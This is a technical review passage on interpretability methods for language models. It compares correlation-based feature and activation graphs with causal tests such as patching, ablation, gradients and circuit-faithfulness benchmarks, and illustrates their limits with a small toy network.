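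*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to three models that answer questions about images. The correlations were calculated over image and text tokens together, and at most the strongest 20% were kept. A probe on these graphs predicted the number of objects in simple computer-generated scenes almost perfectly for two models (R² above 0.99) and well for the third (0.93). On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the probe's accuracy was only 28% to 34%.

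The probe also detected hallucinated responses with 79% to 91% accuracy. A probe that used only the average word vectors of the question and answer reached about 65%. The comparison shows that the graphs contain more information than shallow word statistics. It doesn't show that correlations contain more information than activations, because the baseline didn't use the model's activations.

### Does removing a hub test its edges?

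Both groups also intervened on the models. They looked for hubs, which are nodes with a high degree:

degree of u = sum over all other nodes v of |r(u, v)|

The strongest hubs were mostly the same across texts. In two Qwen2.5 models, Zheng and colleagues picked the 50 strongest hubs in the average graph, and nearly 40 of them were also hubs in the graph of every text. They then set 1% of the nodes in a middle layer to zero while the model took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Zeroing random nodes lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing the strongest hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Zeroing the most active nodes consistently did less damage than zeroing the strongest hubs.

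These falls seem to be relative. Given these models' usual accuracy on MMLU, all five would end up near 25%, which is what guessing would score. If so, the larger models fell further only because they started higher, and all five had lost the ability to answer the test's questions.

The experiments show that hubs matter, but Zheng and colleagues go further and take them as causal evidence that the models use their topological structure. The toy network shows why this doesn't follow. Its degrees, counting only A, B and C, are nearly equal:

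| Component | Degree | Fall in y after zeroing it on the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.97 | 3 |
| B | 1.97 | 1 |
| C | 1.94 | 3 |

B's degree comes entirely from its correlations with A and C, but it has no real connection to either. Zeroing B lowers y only because B feeds the output directly. Ablating a hub therefore tests the node and every path that leaves it. The result would be the same if all the hub's correlations came from a common cause. In the language models, all the graph's edges lie within one layer, so there is no connection to cut.

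Zeroing also removes each node's average, which the Pearson formula subtracts, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with the correlations.

Degree is more convincing as a guide to which nodes a model can do without. When Zheng and colleagues removed the 25% of nodes with the lowest degree from a middle layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it still scored over 51% on MMLU, compared with 30% after a standard pruning method based on activations. Pruning by degree requires only a ranking of nodes, without any claim about the edges.

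He and colleagues got similar results from zeroing hubs in vision-language models. In one model, scaling a single hub up or down reduced accuracy. They also tried to test an edge by overwriting one member of a strongly correlated pair with its partner's activation, the negative of that activation, or random values. Copying the partner's activation did little harm and sometimes helped slightly, random values did moderate harm, and the negated activation did the most harm. They interpret this as evidence that the relation between the two nodes matters, not just the nodes themselves.

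However, the same order would be expected if the two nodes had nothing to do with each other's function. Suppose both activations have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. The average squared change in the overwritten node is then:

| Replacement | Average squared change | With r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's activation | 2 − 2r | 0.2 |
| Unrelated random values | 2 | 2 |
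| Negative of partner's activation | 2 + 2r | 3.8 |

Overwriting a node with a copy of a highly correlated partner barely changes the node, while overwriting it with the negated copy changes it most. A model that depended only on the overwritten node would show the same pattern. A fairer comparison would change the node by the same amount in each condition. He and colleagues caution that the graphs are not literal wiring diagrams.

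### Features that occur together

Correlation graphs of features are easier to read, because many features have a recognisable meaning. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) recorded which of about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were active in each 256-token block of 50,000 documents, then clustered the features by how often they were active in the same block. With two clusters, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. Adding a third cluster split the English features into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

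The cluster for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence tried. The measures can still give very different scores for individual pairs of features. Suppose two features are each active in 1% of blocks and never in the same one. Their simple matching coefficient, the share of blocks where the two agree, is 0.98 because both are usually off, but their phi coefficient is about −0.01. Of the five measures, phi gave the clusters that best matched the features' directions in activation space, and the match was far better than expected by chance.

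These clusters show which features are active on the same kinds of text. They don't show the order in which features activate, since two features count as co-occurring even if they are active 200 tokens apart. Researchers also have to choose the block size. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts co-occurrence in a textbook by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. Features that never share a sentence can easily share a chapter, so larger units favour broad topics over close associations.

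Some co-occurrence graphs have arrows, which are easy to mistake for influence. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used conditional frequencies to arrange features of scientific abstracts into families:

1. For each pair of features, calculate how often the second is active when the first one is, and drop values below 0.1.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop (a maximum spanning tree).
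3. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
4. Follow the arrows from each starting feature to collect its family.

A typical family has a general "parent" feature and several specific "children", which often occur with the parent but less often with each other. The arrows run from general to specific topics. All the features come from a single vector for the whole abstract, so none is upstream of another. In the toy network, the same rule would point arrows from both A and B to C, because C is active less often.

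Edges between layers can at least follow the order in which the model computes them. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) connected features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their Pearson correlation over the tokens of one prompt exceeded 0.9. They removed features active on more than 1% of tokens in general text. The remaining features formed separate groups, and the researchers looked for groups that corresponded to a country, such as China, or to a relation, such as "capital city".

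They tested the groups by intervening on them. For example, when a prompt asked for China's capital, they zeroed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, and the model answered "Abuja". Such swaps worked for 96% of the questions about countries, compared with 83% when they changed only the most influential feature. Swapping the relation worked in 93% of cases, and swapping both at once in 90%. The method worked less well for changing verb forms, where the rates were 48%, 23% and 19%.

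This is good evidence that co-activation can find features that work together, though not for the edges inside a group, and Deng and colleagues also used ablation to choose among the groups. "China" occurs only once in the prompt, and any two features active on that token alone have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the sizes of their activations. The group could therefore contain features that each read "China" independently from the residual stream. To find out whether the features form a chain, the researchers would have to patch one feature's output only where the next feature reads it.

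The features themselves may also be less reliable when they co-occur too often. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its training method for sparse autoencoders can recover every feature only if co-occurrence stays below a critical level. The graph might therefore omit some of the most closely associated features or merge them into one node.

### Fitting a causal graph by regression

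A more ambitious approach is to infer the arrows from the activations. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, did this for GPT-2 Medium on three sets of reasoning questions. They averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over each prompt, trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the averages, and kept the 64 features that were active most often. For each set of questions, they then looked for weights W that predict every feature from the others. With F as the table of activations, one row per prompt, the weights minimise

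‖F − FW‖² + 0.02 × (sum of absolute weights) + 0.05 × h(W)

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second favours graphs with few edges. The third penalises loops:

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

Here W∘W is the table of squared weights, and tr adds up the diagonal. The exponential sums powers of this table, and a power has a positive diagonal entry only if some path returns to the feature where it started. So h(W) is zero when the graph has no loops. The final graphs had between 226 and 260 edges and almost no loops.

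On the five toy inputs, with loops ruled out, this method gives B→A→C. Some component must have no incoming arrow, which leaves all its activations unexplained. Choosing B leaves the least unexplained because its activations are the smallest. B then predicts A exactly. A and B predict C equally well, but A needs a weight of only 2/3 instead of 4/3, so the edge from A has a smaller penalty. The resulting graph contains the true edge A→C and a false edge, B→A.

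Even the correct edge depends on the scale of the activations. If A were x, B were 2x and C still took input only from A, as ReLU(2A − 1), C's activations would be the same. But the method would give A→B→C, and both arrows would be wrong. The acyclicity rule forces the graph to have a direction but provides no information about which direction is right.

Meherab and colleagues tested their graphs with a "causal fidelity score". They compared 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. The effect of zeroing feature i is

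effect of i = average over the features j that i points to of (Σ over prompts |activation of i × Wᵢⱼ|)

The score was each chosen feature's effect divided by a random feature's effect, capped at 10 and averaged over the 20 pairs, so a score of 1 would be chance. Features chosen using the graphs scored 5.65 on average, compared with 3.38 for the features with the most variable activations and 2.48 for the most active features.

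This experiment calculates the effect from the fitted weights W, without intervening on GPT-2. It measures the strength of the arrows on the assumption that they are correct, so a false arrow with a large weight raises the score just as a true one would.

The comparison with random features is another problem, because a random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, which sends the ratio to its cap of 10. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had the same effects as the chosen ones, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68, almost exactly the reported average. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason, and call their score a lower bound. They suggest drawing random features only from those with outgoing arrows. That would be a better comparison, but the effects would still come from W.

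The random baseline, which scored 1.03, is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs would have such a feature only in the denominator, which alone would add 2.5 to the score. The baseline may have used a different calculation. A graph with random arrows also scored close to chance, but this is weak support for the fitted arrows. Spreading 226 arrows evenly at random over 64 features would leave only about 3% of the features with no outgoing arrows, so few ratios would reach the cap.

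Zeroing a feature in GPT-2 itself would be a real intervention, but it could not confirm that these arrows are direct connections, because all 64 features come from the same layer and none takes another as input. To test whether one concept leads to another, a researcher would have to patch the first concept in an earlier layer and measure the second in a later layer.

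## Do causal and correlational scores pick out the same connections?

In the toy network, correlation gives the real edge A→C and the absent edge B→C the same score, while edge patching gives them different scores. Testing whether the two kinds of score also pick out different connections in trained models requires computing both on the same model. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) does this for connections in GPT-2 small. Other comparisons cover single features or neurons.

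### Three ways to build a patch-effect graph

The nodes of a patch-effect graph are states of the residual stream, one for each layer and token position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 12 × 10 = 120 nodes. For each pair of IOI prompts, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri patch the clean state of one node u at a time into the corrupted run and record E(u), the rise in the correct name's logit. Over 100 pairs, each node gets a profile of 100 effects.

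They define three scores for an edge from an earlier node u to a later node v:

- **Direct influence** is the average of E(u, v) − E(u), where E(u, v) is the rise after restoring both nodes.
- **Co-influence** is the Pearson correlation between the profiles of u and v.
- **Partial correlation** is that correlation adjusted for all the other nodes at once. If P is the inverse of the profiles' covariance matrix, the score is −Pᵤᵥ ÷ √(Pᵤᵤ × Pᵥᵥ).

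The last two are correlational scores, even though every number in the profiles comes from an intervention. Patching u measures the effect of u on the logit, and patching v measures the effect of v, but neither experiment changes u and measures how v changes. A high co-influence means that u matters most on the same prompts where v matters most. This could be because u acts through v, or because some pairs of prompts differ more than others, so that every patch has a larger effect on them.

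Both scores are also symmetric, so a separate rule sets the direction of each edge, from earlier layers to later ones and, within a layer, from earlier tokens to later ones.

In the toy network, let the corrupted input always be x = 0 and the clean inputs be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Restoring A raises y by 0, 0, 3, 6 and 9. Restoring C has exactly the same effects, and restoring B raises y by x. The profiles of A and C are identical, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri handle this problem by adding a small constant to each variance, here 0.01:

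| Pair | Co-influence | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.06 |

Co-influence barely separates the real edge from the absent ones, but partial correlation separates them clearly. Partial correlation works here because A affects y only through C. If the network had a second copy of C that also took input from A and contributed to the output, C and its copy would have a co-influence of 1 and a partial correlation of about 0.2, even though neither takes input from the other.

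### What joint patching measures

Direct influence is the only one of the three scores that intervenes on two nodes together, and Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri treat it as the causal standard for the other two. They interpret a large positive value as a sign that v mediates part of u's effect. Applying their printed definition to the toy network, with x = 1 as the clean input, gives the opposite result:

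| Edge | E(u) | E(v) | E(u, v) | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C (real) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B→C (absent) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Restoring A also restores C, because C is recomputed from A. Restoring C separately then adds nothing, so the real edge from A to C scores 0. Restoring B leaves C at its corrupted value, so restoring C as well adds C's whole effect. The formula measures how much restoring v adds once u is restored. This is largest when v matters to the output and u does not affect v, and it shrinks towards zero as v carries more of u's effect.

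A researcher could measure mediation by restoring u while holding v at its corrupted value and seeing how much of u's effect disappears. For A→C, the effect falls from 3 to 0, so C mediates all of it. For B→C, the effect stays at 1, so C mediates none of it.

The overlap E(u) + E(v) − E(u, v) is a rough substitute that can be computed from the runs already made for joint patching. It is 3 for A→C and 0 for B→C. But redundancy can also produce overlap. In the earlier network with 4 × max(P, Q), restoring P alone, Q alone or both raises the output by 4, so the overlap is 4 although no edge connects P and Q.

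### The screened test on GPT-2 small

Scoring every pair of the 120 nodes by joint patching takes 7,140 runs for each pair of prompts, compared with 120 for the two correlational scores. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did not benchmark a full joint-patching graph. Instead, they used half of their prompts to choose 50 edges with high co-influence, 50 with high partial correlation, 50 at random and 50 with low co-influence. They then patched these edges' nodes on the other half:

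| Edges | Activation influence | Significant influence | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 |
| High partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 ± 0.178 |
| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 ± 0.716 |
| Low co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 ± 0.454 |

Activation influence measures the effect on the activation at v, though the paper gives no formula for it. By this measure, edges that scored well on either correlation were about two and a half to three times as strong as random ones. This is evidence that correlated patching effects can point to nodes that influence each other.

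The random edges were a weak baseline, however. In GPT-2, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the states of two tokens at the same layer cannot affect each other. The ordering rule still allows edges that cannot carry influence, such as one from token 8 in layer 3 to token 2 in layer 5. Of the 7,140 ordered pairs, 3,510 are ruled out for one of these two reasons. If the random edges were drawn evenly from all the pairs, about half of them could not have had any influence, which is consistent with the 29 significant results.

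Edges between neighbouring layers at the same token have the opposite advantage. The later state still contains the earlier one, so patching the earlier state strongly affects the later one, and the two have similar profiles. In a smaller check of ten edges, the strongest were in the last token's stream at layers 9 to 11. Co-influence may therefore mostly detect that two nodes are the same stream a few layers apart. Random pairs with the same tokens and the same distance between layers would be a fairer comparison.

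The order is reversed in the mediation column, where edges with high co-influence have the lowest average. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri compute mediation as the effect of restoring both nodes minus the effect of restoring v, which differs from their formula for direct influence. In the toy network, this quantity is 0 for A→C and 1 for B→C, so a true mediator would produce a low value, but so would a node u with no effect at all. The averages are also too uncertain to rank. If the spreads are standard deviations across edges, the random group's average of 0.073 has a standard error of about 0.10.

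### Telling corruptions apart

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri mainly used their graphs to train classifiers that identify which kind of corrupted prompt a graph came from. They kept each node's five strongest outgoing edges and resampled the prompts to make 32 training graphs and 32 test graphs for each corruption. One comparison used two corruptions that differ in how often each name occurs, and another used two with matching name counts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50:

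| Information given to the classifier | Different name counts | Matching name counts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues in the prompts | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Effects of the nodes, without edges | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Co-influence, sign of each edge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Co-influence, local patterns of edges | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Partial correlation, sign of each edge | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Partial correlation, local patterns of edges | 0.55 | 0.92 |
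| Co-influence, edges shuffled | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the first comparison, a classifier can succeed without access to the model. Matching the name counts removes that shortcut, but the node effects alone still give perfect accuracy, so this test cannot detect any benefit from adding the edges. Ignoring edge direction also made no difference.

The same holds in a harder test with four kinds of prompt, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. The signs of the co-influence edges gave 0.75, and the node effects gave 0.76. When the four kinds covered three different tasks, the edge signs gave 0.73, while the node effects and surface cues both gave 0.76.

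These results show that the graphs preserve information about the corruption, but not that their edges are connections. They also show that the two correlational scores produce different graphs, since local patterns of edges were far more informative for co-influence than for partial correlation in the first comparison. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri suggest that joint patching would be unnecessary if its graphs were no more informative than co-influence graphs. Whether they are more informative is still unknown, because the full joint-patching graph is not available. Even if they were clearly more informative, that would not show that mediation was responsible, given what the formula measures.

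### Features that vary with a behaviour and features that change it

The remaining comparisons use scores for single nodes rather than connections. They can show whether causal and correlational scores pick out the same components, which is an easier question than whether they pick out the same edges.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often find features whose activations vary with a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by ablating those features or by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared these two steps in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks that included country capitals, IOI and arithmetic. The metric was the log-probability of the right answer.

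Correlational scores can fail at this even with unlimited data. In the toy network, A is always twice B, so these two formulas give the same output on every input:

y = 3 × ReLU(A − 1) + B

y = 3 × ReLU(2B − 1) + A/2

No record of activations and outputs can distinguish the two formulas, but corrupting A on the clean input lowers y by 3 under the first and by 1 under the second, while corrupting B lowers it by 1 and 3 respectively. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The proof allows a wide range of possible networks, but a researcher with access to the actual model can rule out the alternatives by calculating gradients.

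In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. The figure is this high partly because they compared small groups of prompts. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions, while the models' activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

They also split the error of a correlational prediction into exact parts. Suppose a researcher runs the toy network on the five inputs and fits a straight line to y against B. The slope is 5.8, although raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises y by only 1. The difference of 4.8 has two sources:

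- **An omitted variable.** A rises by 2 whenever B rises by 1. Since y rises by 1.8 per unit of A on average (3 on the three inputs where C is on, 0 on the other two), this adds 3.6.
- **Curvature.** A line fitted across the inputs does not have the same slope as the average of the local slopes. This adds the remaining 1.2.

Ablation adds a third source, because it changes a feature more on prompts where the feature is more active. If the metric is also more sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average change by the average slope gives the wrong answer. This third term was larger than that product for 17% to 52% of the selected features, depending on the model.

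### How far the rankings differ

For each task, Guo and colleagues took the ten features with the steepest fitted slopes and steered each by a small amount. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effects, and they had the opposite sign to the gradient for 21% to 50% of features. The gradient had the same sign as the measured effect for all 380 features, but this is nearly guaranteed, because steering by a small enough amount measures the gradient.

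Ablation is a more demanding test because it makes a larger change. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while the fitted slopes did so in 17% to 35%. The slopes look worse than guessing because they used only the final token. They predict no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues count that as an error. Averaging each feature over the whole prompt removed nearly all these cases, but the predicted change still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate for 16% to 54% of features.

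They also checked which score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The candidates were features that had already passed a test based on FDFI, a correlational importance score that allows for dependence between features. The table gives the number of successes in 28 combinations of model and task, where random choice would average 3.3:

| Ranked by | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
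|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fitted slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Neither correlational score did noticeably better than chance. They could still be useful for finding candidates among thousands of features, since this test included only features that had already passed such a screen. The gradient's advantage nearly disappeared at the largest step, where a linear estimate no longer describes the model.

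A test on held-out prompts compared the effects of ablating sets of up to ten features. In all 28 combinations, ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or fitted slopes. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than the sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24 combinations, and a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23. The average advantage over FDFI was uncertain enough that it could be zero, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect.

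Part of the gradient's success may come from how Guo and colleagues assembled the sets. They chose the gradient sets to have the largest possible combined effect, which favours features that all push the answer in the same direction. The other rules ranked features one at a time, so the effects of the chosen features could cancel.

### Information gain and ablation for neurons

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared rankings on a finer scale. Their prompts contain a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. In five models, they used ablation and patching to find one to nine attention heads that matter for this task. They then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs, which they call neurons, in two ways.

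The causal ranking sets a neuron to zero and measures the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. The correlational ranking uses information gain, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary arithmetic question:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y given b)

Here Y is the type of prompt, b is which of eight equally filled ranges the activation falls into, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the two types are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. A neuron that separates them perfectly then scores 1, and an unrelated neuron scores about 0.

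| Model | Heads searched | Neurons ranked first by the two methods | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.463 |

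The rankings agreed on the top neuron in one of five models and on its head in four. Agreement on the head was guaranteed in Qwen3-8B, where only one head was available, and is weak evidence in Gemma-4-E2B, where there were two.

The two scores may also disagree less about neurons than it seems. The AUC columns show how well the neuron with the largest causal effect distinguishes prompts that ask for network information from others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the original data, this neuron was nearly perfect in four models, including three where information gain ranked a different neuron first. Several neurons may have had almost the same information gain, which would make the top rank nearly arbitrary. Qwen3-8B shows the clearest real difference, because the neuron with the largest causal effect was no better at detecting the task than a random one. Kadir and colleagues ran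 the procedure only once per model.

The last column comes from a different collection of internet records, with trivia questions as the contrast. In four models, the neuron's association with the task fell to near or below chance. A correlational score can depend heavily on which inputs a researcher compares. Kadir and colleagues did not repeat the neuron ablations on the new data, so it is unclear whether the causal ranking is more stable.

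Two causal rankings can also disagree. A second search, which removed heads cumulatively instead of one at a time, selected at most ten heads, and only three to five of them were among the 20 that the first method had selected. Some disagreement between a causal and a correlational ranking is therefore expected, even when both contain useful information.

### Features that match but never activate

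Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested a geometric score. Researchers often credit a sparse autoencoder with finding a feature if one of its learned directions closely matches the feature's known direction. They usually measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This score compares directions, not activity across inputs, so it is not correlational in the sense used so far. But it shares a weakness with correlational scores, which is that it involves no intervention.

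Bal trained a small network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions, then trained one good autoencoder and one deliberately poor one on its activations. A match between a learned feature and a known one counted as causally inert if the learned feature never activated on 500 inputs that contained the known one. Among matches with a similarity of at least 0.90, 2 of 22 were inert in the good autoencoder and 3 of 18 in the poor one. The abstract's figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched pairs counted as inert, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as meeting the 0.90 threshold.

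The inert matches in the good autoencoder had similarities above 0.999. The small network saved space by representing some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for each line. Because its activations can't be negative, that feature responds to one member of the pair and stays at zero for the other. The usual similarity measure ignores sign, so both members appear to have an excellent match.

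Ablating such a feature has no effect on the second member, because the feature's activation is already zero. Steering the feature in the negative direction does have an effect, and in one case it moved the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. So whether the learned feature has a causal connection to the known one depends on whether the researcher removes activity or adds it. A correlation across inputs would have revealed these false matches, because the learned feature is inactive whenever the second member appears alone.

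Bal also examined a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with hand-written prompts. Only seven concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert, and the concepts' directions were estimated from only a handful of prompts.

### When the rankings agree

Similarity tracked causal importance much more closely in Bal's good autoencoder than in the poor one, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.47 between similarity and the logarithm of the ablation score among matches that activated. A score that doesn't use interventions may therefore look reliable on a well-behaved model but fail on a poorly behaved one, where researchers most need a check.

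Agreement also depends on how precise the question is. Correlational scores did reasonably well at identifying a region, such as a group of residual stream states that influence one another, but much worse at identifying the single most influential feature or predicting the sign and size of its effect.

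## Do the resulting graphs reproduce the model's behaviour, and do they stay the same?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by running it alone and comparing its output with the full model's. This tests the graph as a whole, so a circuit can pass even if some of its edges are wrong. Researchers can also repeat the search with other prompts or settings to see whether the same edges appear, and often many of them don't.

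### Measuring faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness in their MIB benchmark as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the metric, usually the logit difference, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty graph. In the toy network, the path x→A→C→output gives y = 3 on its own, the full network gives 4 and the empty graph gives 0, so the path's faithfulness is 0.75.

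The result depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. MIB therefore tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combines the results in two measures. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1. A circuit that outperforms the full model has a faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. If a method's circuits scored 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as if every circuit matched the full model, while CMD would be 0.5.

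Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits, because sizes above 20% of the edges make up 80% of the area. If the faithfulness of a 1% circuit, which has about 325 edges in GPT-2 small, fell from 1 to 0, CMD would rise by only 0.0075. Two methods with nearly equal CMD can therefore differ greatly in faithfulness at sizes small enough for a person to read as a graph.

### How the scoring methods compare

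The table gives CMD for a selection of models and tasks, where lower is better. The last column shows how well each method recovered a planted circuit, where higher is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Gemma-2, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science questions | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
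| Edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

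The second version of EAP-IG blends the activations at each layer instead of the token embeddings, which takes many more passes. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling produces the learned mask by training it over all the edges together.

A random graph scores 0.75, as expected if a random half of the edges recovers none of the behaviour. The gradient methods come far closer to the full model, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best overall. Information Flow Routes, which traces contributions without a corrupted input, did worse than random edges in three of the benchmark's eleven model-task combinations.

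Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though the other methods only estimate what it measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could run it on only a small number of prompts, and it tests edges one at a time. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also treats edges separately and did much better. The learned mask, which does consider edges together, wasn't the best method either.

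MIB also favours methods that resemble its own test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted input. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with mean values as replacements, CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. Selecting whole components instead of edges raised it to 0.38, since all the outgoing edges of a kept component count towards the circuit's size.

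Later methods have mostly improved CPR. Arora and colleagues replaced the gradients in MIB's edge methods with RelP and found that it also worked well for edges between heads and MLP blocks. In the 2025 competition, Mondorf and colleagues' ensemble of gradient scores and learned masks led the leaderboard on both measures. By September 2026, the top entry, with an average score of 5.6, was an edge-level version of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns its attribution scores by training.

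That figure is presumably CPR, and it describes circuits that far overshoot the full model. CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, about six times worse than random edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, compares circuits made of whole components and attributes most of Matryoshka attribution's CPR lead on MIB to overshoot. On its own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR and the worst CMD. The leaderboard's top method is very good at finding parts that push a model towards the right answer, but its circuits poorly reproduce how strongly the full model favours that answer.

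### Why a faithful circuit can have the wrong edges

A faithfulness score depends only on which edges are in the circuit, not on the numbers attached to them. Two sets of edge weights that select the same edges get the same faithfulness score, even if every effect in one set is ten times too large.

The selection can also contain errors that faithfulness misses:

- **False edges cost nothing.** Adding the absent edge B→C to a complete circuit for the toy network leaves y at 4 and faithfulness at 1.
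- **Substitutes are interchangeable.** In the earlier network with 4 × max(P, Q), a circuit with only P and a circuit with only Q are equally faithful, though the model uses both.
- **Omissions can cancel.** If that network's output were 4 × max(P, Q) + 3F + 2G − 2N, the full output would be 7. A circuit without G and N would also give 7, and its faithfulness would be a perfect 1.

A circuit can appear even more accurate under a looser version of the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every edge leaving a component if at least one of those edges is selected. Suppose we select x→A, A→C and C→output in the toy network, along with the false edge B→C. Edge-level evaluation gives y = 3, because the output no longer receives B's clean value. Source-level evaluation gives y = 4, because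 selecting the false edge also keeps B's real edge to the output. In the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Checking the edges themselves requires a network whose wiring is known. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance. The last column of the table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a random real edge scores higher than a random absent one, with ties counted as half. For the five edges patched earlier in the toy network, edge patching has an AUROC of 1 because all three real edges score higher than both absent ones. Pearson correlation would get 0.67, since it ties the real edge A→C with the absent edge B→C and ranks A→output above A→C.

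By this standard, the methods in the table are less impressive than their CMD suggests. EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 0.71, so it ranked an absent edge above a real one almost 30% of the time. Information Flow Routes also scored 0.71, although its circuits on the language models were much less faithful. The two columns can't be compared directly because the planted network isn't one of those language models, but they give little reason to think that a good CMD implies the right edges.

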